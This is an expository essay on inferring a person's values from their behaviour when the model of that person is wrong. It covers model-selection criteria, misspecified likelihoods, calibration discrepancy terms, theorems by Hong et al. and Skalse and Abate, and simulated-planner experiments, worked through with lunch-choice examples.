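The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the maximized likelihood. A lower AIC is better, so a new parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than one unit to improve the score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 that multiplies k with the natural logarithm of the number of observations, so with 400 observed lunches, a new parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about three units.

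In the canteen example, AIC works well. Adding temptation raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.75 at 400 lunches and 1.0 at 800, so AIC scores the two models equally, on average, at 800 lunches, which is also where their estimates have equal error. BIC penalises the extra parameter more heavily and would not favour the structured model, on average, until the record passed 6,000 lunches, even though the simple model gives the worse estimate beyond 800.

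BIC approximates a third measure, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the record averaged over its prior instead of at its best-fitting values. Suppose one model says that a person picks the doughnut exactly half the time, and another says that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The person picks it on six of ten days. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.00098 under the fixed rate. The flexible model reaches 0.00119 at its best-fitting rate of 60%, but only 0.00043 on average, because the average includes rates that fit the record poorly. Marginal likelihood therefore favours the fixed rate by more than two to one. If the person had picked the doughnut on nine days of ten, it would favour the flexible model by nine to one.

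Averaging also accounts for how flexible a model's formula is, while AIC and BIC only count parameters, which can be misleading. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models in which the one with more parameters predicts new data better, even though its advantage in fit stays bounded however much data is collected. BIC's penalty for the extra parameters keeps growing with the data, so BIC eventually chooses the worse predictor. In one example, a model with one explanatory variable overfits more than a model with two.

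### Where the criteria stop helping

All three criteria score a model by the probabilities it gives to behaviour, so they cannot show which of two explanations is right when both give the same probabilities. Suppose the doughnuts are always on display and the person picks them at 73 of 100 lunches. The simple model's best log-likelihood is −58.3. A structured model with a separate temptation term has the same best log-likelihood, because only the sum of its two parameters affects the predictions. The extra parameter therefore makes its AIC worse by 2 (120.7 against 118.7) and its BIC worse by 4.6.

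Selecting a model by AIC or BIC removes a bias term like this every time, whether or not the bias exists, and so does testing on held-out lunches if ties go to the smaller model. The term's removal is therefore not evidence that the person is not tempted.

Marginal likelihood can favour either model, depending on how extreme the recorded behaviour is. If the value gap and temptation have independent bell-shaped priors with variance 1, their sum has variance 2, so the structured model gives more probability to extreme behaviour than a simple model whose value gap has variance 1. Marginal likelihood therefore favours the simple model slightly, by 1.1 to 1, after a long record at 73%, but favours the structured model by almost two to one after a long record at 88%. Neither result is evidence about temptation, because giving the simple model's value gap a variance of 2 would erase the difference.

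### What a wrong model converges to

In the canteen, the structured model was correct. Real people differ from every model of them, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to an estimate in that case as data accumulate. Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the parameter values that make the record most probable. White showed that under fairly general conditions the estimate still settles down to a definite limit, building on earlier results by Robert Berk and Peter Huber. The limit is the member of the assumed family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

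divergence = the sum over all outcomes of true probability × log(true probability ÷ model's probability)

The estimate's limit may not equal the quantity the analyst wanted, so an estimate can be stable and precise but wrong. White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid for a misspecified model, and gave tests for misspecification.

Suppose an observer models the person who picks the doughnut 73% of the time at the counter and 27% of the time a week ahead, but assumes one fixed value gap with β = 1. The best-fitting gap is the one that matches the overall share of doughnuts, so the estimate for the same person depends on where the records came from. If 90% of them come from the counter, unlimited data give a value gap of 0.77 in favour of the doughnut. If 10% do, the gap is 0.77 in favour of the salad.

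Actions that a model treats as nearly impossible also have a large effect on the divergence. When an action with a modelled probability of one in a million happens, it lowers the log-likelihood by 13.8, about as much as 44 choices that the model predicted with 73% probability each. A few such actions can therefore change the inferred reward function substantially.

Bayesian observers usually converge to the same limit. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally not the effects of a poor model. The reported uncertainty is also unreliable, since a 95% interval from a misspecified model may not contain even the limit 95% of the time. One remedy Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called a learning rate, so that the observer updates more cautiously. Others replace the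 log-likelihood with a measure less sensitive to outliers. Under misspecification, estimates based on these measures generally converge to a different value, so the analyst still has to decide which value they want.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that Bayesian inference sometimes fails to get near the limit for a very long time. In their introductory example, the true relationship is a flat line at zero. Half of the data points scatter around the line, and the other half sit exactly on it, at the origin. The analyst considers polynomials of every degree up to 50 and gives substantial prior probability to the simple ones, including the flat line. The only false assumption is that the noise is the same everywhere.

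The points at the origin cause the error, even though they appear to support the flat line. After 100 points, the Bayesian average over the polynomials is a wiggly curve that predicts badly. Many wiggly curves can agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere, so a mixture of them imitates the uneven noise that no single model allows for. The mixture then gives high probability to the data while getting the underlying line wrong.

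In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used up to 100 explanatory variables, of which four mattered. When the noise assumption was true, Bayesian inference performed very well, and equally well with 50 or 100 variables. When the assumption was false, it performed very poorly and needed much more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems. A procedure they call SafeBayes, which picks the learning rate by testing successive predictions, did well in both conditions. In the polynomial example, it chose a rate of about 0.4.

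They describe the set-up as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way, but its ingredients are common in value inference. A Boltzmann-rational model with a single β assumes that people are equally reliable in all choices, although they almost never slip on some decisions and often slip on others. If a designer keeps the single β and adds a long list of possible biases, the model has a false noise assumption and many spare parameters, and the bias terms might be fitted to differences in reliability. A regression experiment doesn't show that this happens with human models, but it does give a reason to let β vary before adding more biases.

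### A flexible term for everything the model leaves out

Engineers have the same problem with simulations of physical systems. They adjust a simulation's unknown parameters until its output matches measurements, a process called calibration, but no simulation is exactly right. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for whatever the simulation gets wrong:

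measurement = simulation(conditions, parameters) + discrepancy(conditions) + noise

They modelled the discrepancy as an unknown smooth curve, using a Gaussian process, which is a prior over curves. In a model of human behaviour, the counterpart would be a flexible bias term that absorbs any systematic gap between predicted and actual behaviour without specifying its cause.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested the idea on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the simulation, work is simply efficiency × effort. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the output as effort rises, so that the real machine produces 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort). O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the estimates of efficiency when the analyst ignores the discrepancy, with their standard deviations:

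| Range of effort observed | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

The limit depends on the range of efforts observed, as White's result implies, and it never equals the true value of 0.65. With efforts between 0.1 and 4, the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and more than six after 91, so more data make the analyst more certain of a wrong value.

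Adding the discrepancy term helps with part of the problem. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer narrows around the wrong value as data accumulate, but it still doesn't include 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are accurate and improve with more measurements. Predictions at an effort of 6, outside that range, are vague, and more measurements within the range don't improve them.

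O'Hagan explains the failure as non-identifiability. Whatever efficiency the analyst assumes, some discrepancy curve exactly accounts for the gap between the model's prediction and the machine's output. At an effort of 4 the machine produces 2.17, which could be an efficiency of 0.65 with a loss of 0.43, or an efficiency of 0.5 with an unexplained gain of 0.17. The choice between them depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies of either sign, even though real friction only causes losses, so it favours efficiencies near 0.565, where the leftover errors are small.

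To correct this, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan wrote into the prior what they knew about friction, namely that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, starts out flat, and slopes downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind.

Leaving the discrepancy out is no safer. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) points out that calibration then forces the parameters to compensate for structural faults in the simulation. In O'Hagan's second example, an object warms and then cools. As the observation window grows, the estimated cooling parameter rises from 0.159 to 0.401, close to the true 0.413, but the estimated heating rate rises from 10.57 to 12.77, further from the true 10. An analyst who checked only the cooling parameter would wrongly think that the longer window had fixed the model.

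The difficulty remains more than twenty years later. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that many still consider Kennedy and O'Hagan's method a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, but that the prior on the discrepancy can influence the parameter estimates however much data the analyst collects. According to *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the value that the method estimates also depends on the smoothness assumptions built into the Gaussian process.

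One of several repairs researchers have tried is to measure more than one kind of output. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) recommends this because the same parameters must then be consistent with every output. The method resembles watching a person in several environments, and both rely on the parameters staying the same from one output or environment to the next.

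Another repair, which *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) attributes to Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu, is to define the "true" parameter as the one that brings the simulation closest to reality on average. This makes the parameter identifiable. For the simple machine observed at efforts from 0.1 to 4, however, it gives a value of 0.565, which is a sensible target for predictions in that range but is not the machine's efficiency. The equivalent in value inference would be to define a person's values as the reward function that makes the human model fit best, which would count every systematic mistake as something the person wants.

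The machine is also an easier case than a person because its efficiency has a meaning independent of the simulation, as the rate at which effort becomes work when effort is very low. Physicists know that friction vanishes at very low effort, whereas the observer at the canteen only assumes that temptation vanishes when the doughnuts are in the cupboard.

### Correcting one error out of two

Correcting only one of two offsetting biases can make an estimate worse. As an invented example, suppose a procrastinator also overestimates how long work will take, and the true weight this person puts on finishing a report is 1.0. Overestimating the work leads to an early start, which raises the inferred weight by 0.4, and procrastination lowers it by 0.3. A model that ignores both biases infers a weight of 1.1. Correcting only the overestimate gives 0.7, and correcting only the procrastination gives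 1.4. The error grows from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.4, and an observer has to correct both biases to get 1.0.

Correcting one of the two errors always helps if they have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it helps only when the error removed is more than twice as large as the one left. With errors of +0.4 and −0.1, for instance, removing the +0.4 reduces the size of the total error from 0.3 to 0.1.

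The political scientist Kevin Clarke made this argument about regression in 2005. A study usually omits several relevant variables, and adding one of them as a control can increase the distortion from the rest, although researchers commonly add controls expecting each one to reduce it. *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and The Possibility of Overadjustment* (Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda, 2018) examines the case where two confounding factors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so that adjusting for one makes the estimate worse.

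Clarke also held that adding a variable could only raise the variance of the estimate or leave it unchanged. Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, showed that the variance can fall, particularly when the new variable is only weakly correlated with the one of interest. For example, if guests score two soups out of ten and some guests are harsh about everything, allowing for harshness removes noise from the comparison. Clarke (2012), in *More Phantom Than Menace*, replied that such gains are unlikely in practice and don't justify the other drawbacks of adding a variable. They disagree about how often the gains occur, which for human models depends on the bias term. A term for harshness is more likely to reduce the variance than one for temptation, because harshness has little to do with which soup a guest prefers, whereas temptation is hard to tell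 apart from a liking for doughnuts.

The possibility that errors offset each other is not by itself a good reason to leave a known error uncorrected. Suppose two errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Removing one makes the estimate worse about 35% of the time but halves the average squared error. A designer who knows nothing about the remaining error should therefore make the correction.

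The case is different when the errors are linked, and people often link them on purpose. Someone who knows they procrastinate may pad their estimates of how long work will take, or set their watch five minutes fast. A model that includes the padding but not the procrastination will tend to make the estimate of their values worse, and averaging over many such people will not cancel the error.

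## Theorems on how an error in the human model reaches the inferred reward

No human model is exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about this.

Both theorems concern an observer who describes the reward function by a list of numbers, the reward parameters, and estimates them by maximum likelihood. They relate how accurately a human model predicts behavior to how accurately the observer can infer the reward with it. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts when both have the same reward function. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and the true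 parameters.

### A tiny error in the model and a huge error in the reward

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. Hong and colleagues prove that for any human model, any record of actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who fits the model within that tolerance but whose reward parameters are inferred with a large error. The fit holds in every situation and under every reward function, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky record.

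In the example, actions and a single reward parameter both range from 0 to 1. People with a parameter near 0 prefer low actions, and people with a parameter near 1 prefer high ones. The only recorded action is 1, so an observer with a Boltzmann-rational model infers a parameter near 1. But suppose people with a parameter below 0.001 have a weakness that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a window 10⁻¹⁵ wide around the recorded one. The weakness shifts less than a millionth of the total probability, and the divergence stays below 0.00001. It still raises the log-probability of the recorded action by about 21 for these people, so an observer who knew about it would conclude that the parameter is near 0.

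The construction works because it starts with a record and then tailors the person to it. A second record from the same person would almost certainly miss the window, and a long one would lead the observer to roughly the right answer. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice. The construction also depends on continuous actions. At a lunch counter with two popular dishes, no bias could make one of them a billion times more likely, and even a much smaller change would show up in the orders.

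### When a small error stays small

The encouraging theorem puts a ceiling on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between person and model

The left side averages over the records the person might produce. The right side averages over the situations the person actually gets into, and it compares the person with the model only at the true reward. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of the behaviour falls at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. When c is large, behaviour reveals the reward precisely.

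With unlimited data, the model's average log-probability for the person's actions, given the true reward, is below the best possible value by exactly the divergence. Switching to the best-fitting reward can therefore raise it by at most that amount. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best fit has an average log-probability at least (c ÷ 2) × d² lower, so the true reward can't be far from the best fit if the divergence is small.

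As an invented example, suppose someone likes doughnuts and salad equally, but temptation adds 0.5 to the doughnut's pull, with β = 1. They pick the doughnut 62% of the time. Given the true value gap of 0, a simple model predicts 50%, which is a divergence of 0.03. The model infers a gap of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The theorem guarantees a squared error below 0.86 if the observer considers value gaps from −2 to 2, but only below 15 if the range is −5 to 5, because choices reveal little about the size of a gap when people nearly always choose the same option.

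Strong log-concavity also fails in some ordinary-looking problems. Hong and colleagues explain that, for it to hold, an action that loses its appeal as a reward parameter rises must not regain it as the parameter rises further. They give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

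They also work out the ceiling on the divergence for two biases. For false beliefs about what actions lead to, it is

2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × largest error in the believed probabilities

and for short-sightedness, where the person discounts with one factor and the model with another, it is

2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ ((1 − model's γ) × (1 − person's γ)) × difference between the two factors

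Both upper bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers are very large. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, which has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000. If the probabilities are off by 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is below 750, whereas the divergence in the doughnut example was 0.03.

### Whether better models steadily improve inference

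Hong and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. A better human model lowers this bound, but the error itself can still rise while staying below it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that, under their assumptions, "refining the human model will monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward".

Suppose the same person orders equally often at the counter, where temptation adds 0.5 to the doughnut's appeal, and a week ahead, where an idealised self-image subtracts 0.5. A simple model that ignores both biases correctly infers a value gap of 0. A richer model that captures the week-ahead bias exactly but ignores temptation infers a gap of 0.25. Yet the richer model predicts better given the true reward, with an average divergence of 0.015 instead of 0.03, which halves its ceiling.

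Adding a real bias to the model may not lower the theorem's upper bound. If a procrastinator also overestimates how long work will take, a model with only the procrastination predicts a late start. That is further from what the person does than the simple model's prediction, so the richer model is worse by the theorem's measure. A designer can't easily check for this, because measuring the divergence requires the true reward.

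Hong and colleagues also assume that, under the correct human model, the true reward is the only one that fits the record best. They do this to set identifiability aside, but the assumption also excludes sampling noise, so it removes two of the main dangers of added structure. If the human model is exactly right, the ceiling on error is zero, which implies perfect inference even from ten lunches. Real records that short are noisy, so a designer can't use the theorem to judge whether an extra parameter is worth the loss of precision.

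### The experiments

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the reward error stays small under more natural biases. They built three small gridworlds in which an agent can head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent must avoid lava and has a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted, but the observer's model allowed for neither bias. As the biases grew, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The calculations were exact, so the results contain no sampling noise.

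The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push, and others had not finished training. Each partly trained pilot's skill stayed fixed, whereas a real beginner improves while being recorded. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* addresses the case where skill improves.

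For the human test, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated this clone as the true person. They started the observer's model at near-perfect flying, and the reward error fell as they gradually mixed in the clone's behaviour until the model and the clone were identical.

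This supports the claim that removing error from a human model helps, but the test was favourable to it. Mixing in more of the true behaviour can never raise the divergence, so only the fall in the reward error was a finding. The mixing also shrinks every error in the same proportion. A designer doesn't have the true behaviour and has to write down a bias, perhaps a misjudgement of gravity, which may have the wrong form or size, or may correct one error and leave another. The experiment never added a wrong structure. Like the gridworlds, it also had only one number to infer, so it couldn't show what happens when a flexible reward function leaves more room for error.

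### Which errors each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) assume an observer with unlimited data and a wrong human model, and ask which errors in the model never lead to a bad reward function. They use two standards to judge the inferred reward function. The looser standard requires it to recommend the same best behaviour as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

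They apply both standards to three models of human behaviour: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The last assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Human model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
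| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the safest of the three. Suppose soup is worth 3 to someone, a sandwich 2 and a salad 0, but this person orders soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and the sandwich 10%. No value of β produces those percentages from those rewards. An observer using the model correctly concludes that soup is best, but wrongly concludes that salad is better than the sandwich. When the soup runs out, the observer would therefore choose salad for someone who prefers the sandwich.

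This tolerance does not extend to many of the biases that lead people to build structured models. For a procrastinator who should start today but usually waits, the best action is not the most frequent one, and the same is true of Alice at the doughnut shop.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's result as showing that an incorrect human model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. This summary is fair if the reward function must rank all behaviours correctly, but too strong if it only needs to identify the best behaviour. The paper proposes learning to infer rewards from behaviour using examples whose rewards are already known, instead of assuming a human model.

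### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics (the probabilities that an action leads to each possible result). Skalse and Abate explain the discount factor problem with a three-location example, and the version here adds numbers. A traveller can go straight to the station or stop at a café on the way. The traveller's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91.

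Suppose the observer adds 910 to the reward for reaching the café and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At the observer's assumed discount factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as 910, so the two changes cancel. The predicted behaviour stays the same, and the observer can't rule the changes out from the record. At the traveller's real discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts as only 900, so the café stop looks 10 better than it is. The observer can't detect changes of any size in the same ratio. If both were a hundred times larger, the stop would look 1,000 better than it is, which could outweigh everything else the traveller cares about.

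An error in the observer's model of the dynamics does similar damage. Suppose the observer thinks an action succeeds 50% of the time, but it really succeeds 60% of the time. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure averages zero at 50%, and so does the reverse. The observer can't tell the two rewards apart, but at 60% the first averages 2 and the second −2. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects every human model that derives its predictions from the values of optimally chosen actions, so adding a bias after computing those values can't remove it.

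In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function when the reward function is unrestricted, contrary to what they had supposed in their 2023 paper. They used a measure of distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all behaviour identically, at 1 they rank it in exactly opposite order, and at about 0.5 they are practically unrelated. In the unrestricted case, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

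They also proved that, for any human model in which small changes in the reward make only small changes in behaviour, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. In the simplest case, the person is nearly indifferent, and a drop from 50.1% to 49.9% in how often they choose the doughnut reverses the ranking. A nearly indifferent person loses almost nothing if the observer gets the order wrong, but the distance measure counts this as a total error because it ignores the overall strength of preferences.

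### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues' upper bound on the error in the inferred reward shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does, while Skalse and Abate find that even the smallest error can be disastrous. These results are compatible because they allow different reward functions. A hidden loan changes the reward function without changing behaviour, so the log-probability is flat in that direction, the strong log-concavity constant c is zero, and the bound is infinite. Strong log-concavity rules out such loans, and they cannot occur in a gridworld with a single unknown number.

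Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and for leaving strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to using squared distance to compare rewards. If one reward values a doughnut 1 more than a salad and another values it 2 more, the two are far apart by that measure, though both favour the doughnut. Rewards with gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 are close together but favour different lunches.

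Their results describe the worst case. A model fails if the observer could confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if the observer would do well with nearly all others. They acknowledge this, and show that the negative results can disappear when the observer knows more about the reward. For example, if a person cares about only one event, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which behaviour is best. Hidden loans are impossible in that case, since a loan needs both a gain and a loss.

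### What this means for a discounting bias

Under these theorems, a designer is not safe either modeling short-sightedness or leaving it out. Leaving it out assumes the wrong discount factor for a short-sighted person, but so does including it at 0.80 when the person's factor is 0.82. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount vary a good deal, so small errors of this kind are almost certain. Their robustness theorem covers only constant discount factors, and they left the hyperbolic case open. They later proved that hyperbolic discounting leaves values ambiguous even when it is known exactly, so there is little reason to expect better in that case.

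Even without a guarantee, one of the two choices can be better than the other. In the café example, halving the error in the discount factor halves the damage from a loan of a given size. If the designer can rule out large loans, a discount factor closer to the person's own lowers the worst-case damage, as Hong and colleagues' ceiling also implies. A bias term is therefore more likely to help once the designer has restricted the reward function to a few plausible features. With a flexible reward function, such as a neural network that can reward any step, even a good estimate of the bias may not protect the result.

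### Limited data and a deliberately wrong discount factor

With little data, assuming the wrong discount factor can improve performance. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who plan optimally with a known type of discounting, and compare how well a system performs after learning from them with different assumed factors. They prove an upper bound on the loss that has two parts. One comes from estimating the reward from few examples, and grows as the assumed factor rises, because a more far-sighted planner can produce a wider variety of behaviour and so can overfit more. The other comes from planning with a factor below the expert's, and shrinks as the assumed factor approaches the expert's.

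Suppose the true factor is 0.95, the largest reward is 1, and the logarithmic term in their formula, which reflects the variety of possible behaviour, is 10. With 1,000 recorded actions, the ceiling is about 57 at the true factor and 19 at a factor of 0.80. With 100,000 actions, it is about 6 at the true factor and 15 at 0.80. The loss cannot exceed 20 in any case, so the ceiling of 57 guarantees nothing, and comparing ceilings is only a rough guide to which factor is better. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on four tasks, where choosing the factor by cross-validation supported their analysis.

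They measured how well the system performed, not how close its reward function came to the true one, so the result doesn't show that a shorter horizon recovers values better. It does show that the best-performing discount factor can be well below the expert's own simply because the record of behaviour is short. A designer who interpreted that factor as a human bias would wrongly conclude that someone who plans far ahead is short-sighted.

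In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extend earlier results to cover limited data and an imperfect human model together. In their setting, the observer chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They prove that one part of the loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while another part, due to the error in the human model, remains. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested.

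For a wrong β, the remaining part grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 50% can make it 25 times as large as an error of 10% would. Skalse and Abate found a wrong β harmless, but they considered only how the reward function ranks behaviour. Villin and colleagues also give credit for randomness, so the strength of the reward matters as well as its ranking of behaviour.

Their guarantee requires that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment used. This condition holds for someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or more erratic than the observer assumes. It may fail for people who plan short-sightedly, because they can seem to dislike a café at the end of a long walk and like the same café when it is next door.

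## Simulated people whose true rewards are known

The theorems on misspecification mostly describe worst cases, but a designer also needs to know how large the errors usually are. Measuring them requires the true reward function, which nobody has for a real person. Chan and colleagues explain that asking people for their rewards doesn't help, because the experimenter has to decide which biases affected the answers and wouldn't notice a wrong decision. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a volunteer has, and most people have several at once.

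Simulation avoids both problems. A programmer writes a reward function, gives it to a planner with a chosen bias, and records the behaviour. An inference method then estimates the reward function from the behaviour alone, and the programmer compares the estimate with the original. But a simulated person has only the bias in the program, so a structured model that contains the same equation is correct, which it would never be for a real person. Simulations therefore favour structured models unless the experimenter puts errors into those models.

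### A planner learned by a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested their planner network on simulated people who moved around random 14×14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One person planned optimally and five were biased. Two of the biased people were hyperbolic discounters, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. A third planned only a few steps ahead, a fourth overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and a fifth underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose moves with Boltzmann probabilities, for a total of twelve people.

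The learned planner was a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration works out how good each square is by repeatedly updating its value from its neighbours' values. The network's layers are designed to perform similar updates with adjustable weights, so it can be trained to imitate a biased planner. To infer rewards, the system holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

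For each person, Shah and colleagues generated 8,000 demonstrations, each one a record of what the person would do from every square of a grid. They tried two ways of training the network. The first used 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. The second used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

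They compared these with two networks that assumed a human model, one trained on optimal behaviour and the other on Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They also tested an exact planner, which ran a smoothed version of value iteration without a network. To score a method, they let a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below for the noise-free and noisy groups come from the scores they report for each person:

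| Method | Six noise-free people | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
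| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Without the near-optimal start, nothing ruled out the absurd planners in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, and the inferred rewards were useless. The score was 2.6% for each of the twelve people, as if the inferred rewards did not depend on whom the system had watched. Acting on random rewards would earn about zero, because positive and negative rewards were about equally common.

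### What the averages hide

Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their evidence is a comparison on the optimal person, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 86.2%. The 86.2% seems to come from the wrong column of the full results. It matches the score of a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards, which averaged 85.0% over all twelve people. The method as they define it adjusts both at once and scored 88.5% on the optimal person. Using that score reduces the loss from about 12 points to about 10, which doesn't change the argument.

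The exact planner's average of 71.9% over all twelve people is harder to reconcile with the abstract. The explanation is that the planner also assumes a human model, one that suits people who don't make random slips. Because it expects no slips, it has to interpret each one as a preference. It scored 95.8% on the noise-free people but only 48.1% on the noisy ones, and as little as 8.7% on two of them. Its scores on the noisy people closely follow those of the network that assumed optimal behaviour, which scored 8.5% and 7.0% on the same two.

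The abstract's claim therefore holds for the noise-free people. For them, learning the planner from known rewards did no better than assuming optimal behaviour with the same kind of network, and using a network at all lowered performance by about nine points. For the noisy people, the learned planners did far better than the exact one. The results don't include an exact Boltzmann-rational planner, the comparison that would settle the matter. In the interview with Filan, Shah said the Boltzmann-rational assumption would do better without the network.

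The planner learned from a near-optimal start averaged 86.4%, but nearly all of its advantage over the simple assumptions could have come from learning whether a person made random slips, rather than from learning about bias. A system that only found out whether each person was noisy would average 85.7% if it then used the network that assumed optimal behaviour for noise-free people and the Boltzmann-rational one for noisy people.

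The planner learned from known rewards did better, at 89.5%, but almost all of this further gain came from two simulated people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, against 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann-rational network. These improvements are the clearest evidence in the experiment for modelling a bias. But on the overconfident people, noisy or not, the learned planner scored about five points below the better simple assumption.

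The scoring was also lenient because, as Shah told Filan, it depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals its location, even by an odd route. This is probably why the exact planner, which ignored every bias, still averaged 95% on the five noise-free people who had a bias. It did worst on the short-sighted person (87.5%), who may never notice a distant reward. Ignoring a bias might lower the score more in a task that required weighing several rewards against each other.

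### Good predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls of the grids and tested how well each method predicted the person's next action. The network trained without a near-optimal start was the most accurate for all twelve people, predicting 62% to 73% of actions correctly. The exact planner was the least accurate for all twelve, at 20% to 26%. Many squares have several equally good moves, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

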